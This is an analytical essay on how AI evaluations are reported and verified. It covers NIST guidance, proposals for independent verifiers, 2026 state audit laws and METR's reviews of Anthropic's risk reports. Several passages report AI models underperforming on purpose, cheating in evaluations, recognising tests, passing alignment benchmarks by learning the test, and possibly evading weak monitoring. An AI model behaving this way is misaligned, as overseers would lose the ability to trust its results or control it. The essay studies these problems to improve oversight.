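Several bodies have written standards or guidance on reporting AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, meant to give outsiders enough information to judge the tests. One problem it describes is that a report can make a model look too weak. A model may score low because testers failed to draw out its best performance (poor elicitation), not because of its own limits. A developer might also publish results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which don't show what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. The standard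 combines earlier recommendations, including elicitation guidelines from the UK AI Security Institute (under its former name) and proposals for comparing models with people.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft of a voluntary guide for testing language models with ordinary benchmarks. It said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

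A second NIST document deals with uncertainty. A benchmark score describes performance on a fixed set of questions, but readers usually want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST calls this generalized accuracy and estimates it with statistical models that allow for differences between questions. In the simplest model of this type:

Log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

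Separating a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions matters when testers ask each question several times. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions ten times each, always getting the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Someone who treated these as 1,000 independent answers would report 80% with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. But the repeated answers add no evidence about how the model would do on new questions, so the margin for those should be based on 100 questions, which makes it about 8 points. NIST tried its approach to separating ability from difficulty on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

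NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other guides, including NIST's draft. Omitting interpretation is a reasonable way to keep a technical guide short, but many forensic hair examiners made their errors when interpreting results.

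Nobody seems to have published a count of how many developers follow any of these documents. The closest evidence is Bean and colleagues' finding that few benchmark papers used statistics to compare results. But most of those papers came before the new guidance, and they covered the work of benchmark makers rather than companies reporting on their own products. The finding shows that there was plenty to improve, but it doesn't show whether the standards have helped.

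NIST also runs its own voluntary AI Technology Evaluation, in which it tests developers' models on blind data and scores them all in the same way (Defense One, 2026). The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Blind data make it much harder for a model to score well using memorised answers. But developers who expect a bad score can choose not to take part, so the published results may come from the more confident companies.

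### Choosing and paying the verifier

Outside checks can fail in the same ways as the tools they examine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) considers how to prevent this. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside body, licensed or designated, that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria. The companies that develop the most powerful models currently usually decide whether to give evaluators access, and often choose and pay them. Evaluators have complained of limited access and very short deadlines. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that this will make evaluation on the companies' own terms seem normal.

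Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. An AI evaluator that depends on repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

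Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing the agreed work, whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not choose its own evaluator. Evaluators could not sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they assess.

Precedents for this plan show that charging companies for supervision is workable, but there is less experience of having a fund assign the testers. Public companies in the US pay fees to a board that supervises auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund the regulator's review of their products, but the companies run the trials. Britain's financial regulator comes closer to the plan, because it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

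The paper borrows two other ideas from forensic science. The first is the foundation review, which NIST carries out on forensic methods. A foundation review of an AI evaluation method would establish what the method can measure and under what conditions. Evaluators would have to say when no validated method exists for a question. This would matter a great deal for claims about a model's honesty, because researchers do not yet have good examples for testing deception detectors.

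The other is blind proficiency testing, in which an organiser slips simulated cases into an evaluator's routine work. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to check their examiners, and blind tests show how people perform when they do not know they are being tested. For AI, an organiser might plant a known flaw in a model and send it to an evaluator as an ordinary job. The test would measure how often the evaluator finds such flaws, but not whether the evaluator would find kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

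Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. Otherwise, a company might do better by withholding records than by handing over unfavourable ones. They cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data, which impeded the audits. A finding of insufficient evidence would at least have stopped anyone from assuming that an unfinished audit had found no problems.

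Finally, a finding would apply only to a stated version, purpose, group of users and set of safeguards. A favourable result for a classroom tutor would not show that the same model is suitable for screening job applicants. This requirement is similar to the reporting checklist, and it would prevent a company from using one narrow evaluation to advertise a whole brand.

Most of the institutions in this plan do not exist, and Kalkar and colleagues have no trial showing that these institutions would work together. Two of them also organise a testing initiative of the kind the paper recommends, which gives them a stake in the subject. Their case against letting companies choose whichever evaluator will judge them most favourably is still strong, but their case for building so many new bodies is weaker, because a simpler scheme might remove most of the conflict of interest at lower cost.

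### State laws in 2026

Four US states passed laws on AI verifiers or audits in 2026. Virginia's law only commissions a study of whether verifiers would be useful, and the table shows the other three laws. Kalkar and colleagues summarise all four, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds details of the California registry.

| Law | What it sets up | Whether AI companies must undergo a check | Timing |
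|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers | No | Passed in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits by outsiders, focused on catastrophic risks | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Official designation of verifiers | No | Verifiers need designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A registry of AI auditors | No | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |

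The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. SB 813 lets organisations earn designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to hire them. From 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits. Those audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so passing one would not necessarily show that a model can do what its maker claims.

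Illinois has nearly the opposite arrangement. It requires the largest developers to undergo audits by competent, financially independent auditors, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, it does not name a body to decide who qualifies. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) presents the California laws as a follow-up to the Illinois one. The two approaches could complement each other if Illinois accepted only auditors that a public body had vetted.

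Companies have a reason to volunteer for Connecticut's pilot because verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This could encourage careful testing, but if companies may choose among the five verifiers, it could also encourage them to look for the most lenient one.

A software industry association opposed the California laws, arguing that they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some force, since a designation based on immature methods could give those methods undeserved authority. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require licensed verifiers to assess large developers every six months.

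### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

None of these laws had yet produced an audit when METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a safety claim by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considered whether misalignment in the company's models could lead to a catastrophe. Its eight main claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which hardly counts as an independent check.

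In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

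It may seem odd to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. A simplified formula shows how both can be reasonable:

Risk of catastrophe = chance that a model is dangerously misaligned × chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance a model is misaligned could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the chance that a misaligned model could cause harm is 0.1%. The risk is then between 0.001% and 0.05%, which is low despite the uncertainty. If a more capable model raises the second chance to 20%, the risk is between 0.2% and 10%. A conclusion that depends on weak capabilities therefore stops holding as models improve, even if their alignment gets no worse.

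The case resembles the DNA match in *Castro*, which was correct although the laboratory had not shown that it was, but here METR had a separate reason to believe the conclusion. A pass-or-fail verdict on Anthropic's claim would have hidden why the risk was low, which was the most useful part of the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had described its own systems correctly. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

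Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Allowing such a critical review to be published counts in the company's favour. But if developers can generally veto reviews, published reviews may be less critical than unpublished ones. Polygraph studies based on confessions had a similar bias, because they left out many of the test's failures.

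METR had more access in its next assessment but much less freedom to describe what it saw. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerned the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

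Readers therefore have to take part of METR's reasoning on trust. This is better than trusting Anthropic's reasoning, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but third parties still cannot check the inference. A second outside opinion would help most where the evidence has several plausible interpretations, as much of the redacted evidence did.

Version control matters for reviews too. METR (2026) issued two versions of its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to update the public report in line with the second. Someone who used the first version to criticise the updated report could be objecting to a passage that no longer existed.

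### What closer checking costs

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not usually make structured claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned during training to pass that kind of test. Cotra is right that an audit cannot supply a missing method, but auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and reported every result.

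An audit of a claim that nobody can measure may well become a checklist. Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative evaluation industry would sell simple checklists with little scientific value. A company could then pass by stating its sample size and naming its tester, even if the test measured the wrong thing.

Checklists can be useful if they ask for facts that affect the conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" before releasing GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. The review is stronger evidence than the checklist because it used records of what the model did, while the checklist depended on OpenAI answering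 truthfully.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a test that takes six months may describe a model that few people still use. An annual audit would examine about one release in six, unless it looked at the developer's procedures instead of a single model. Waiting for a check may also keep people from using a tool that works. It makes sense to reserve slow checks for uses with severe or irreversible consequences. The same model might draft emails without any outside evaluation but need one before it screens job applicants.

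There are better reasons for secrecy in AI than there were in Cybercheck's case. Anthropic told METR it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and details of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a shorter statement of the result and its limits. That statement could nearly always include the number of trials, the setup, the error rates and who paid, because these rarely reveal anything dangerous. But if only a few insiders can see the evidence, fewer people can find mistakes in it.

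Strict reporting rules may also lead people to understate what AI can do. A seller who faces penalties for an unsupported claim, but not for saying too little, has a reason to leave out a real capability that would be expensive to prove. A developer has a further motive to understate dangerous capabilities, since a low score may let it release a model sooner. A tester wary of hype may stop after a few failed attempts and report that the model cannot do the task.

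A claim that a model cannot do something needs the same details as a claim that it can. If a model fails to break into a test network in ten independent attempts, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker who can try many times needs only one success. A fair report would include the ten failures, that upper limit, which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.
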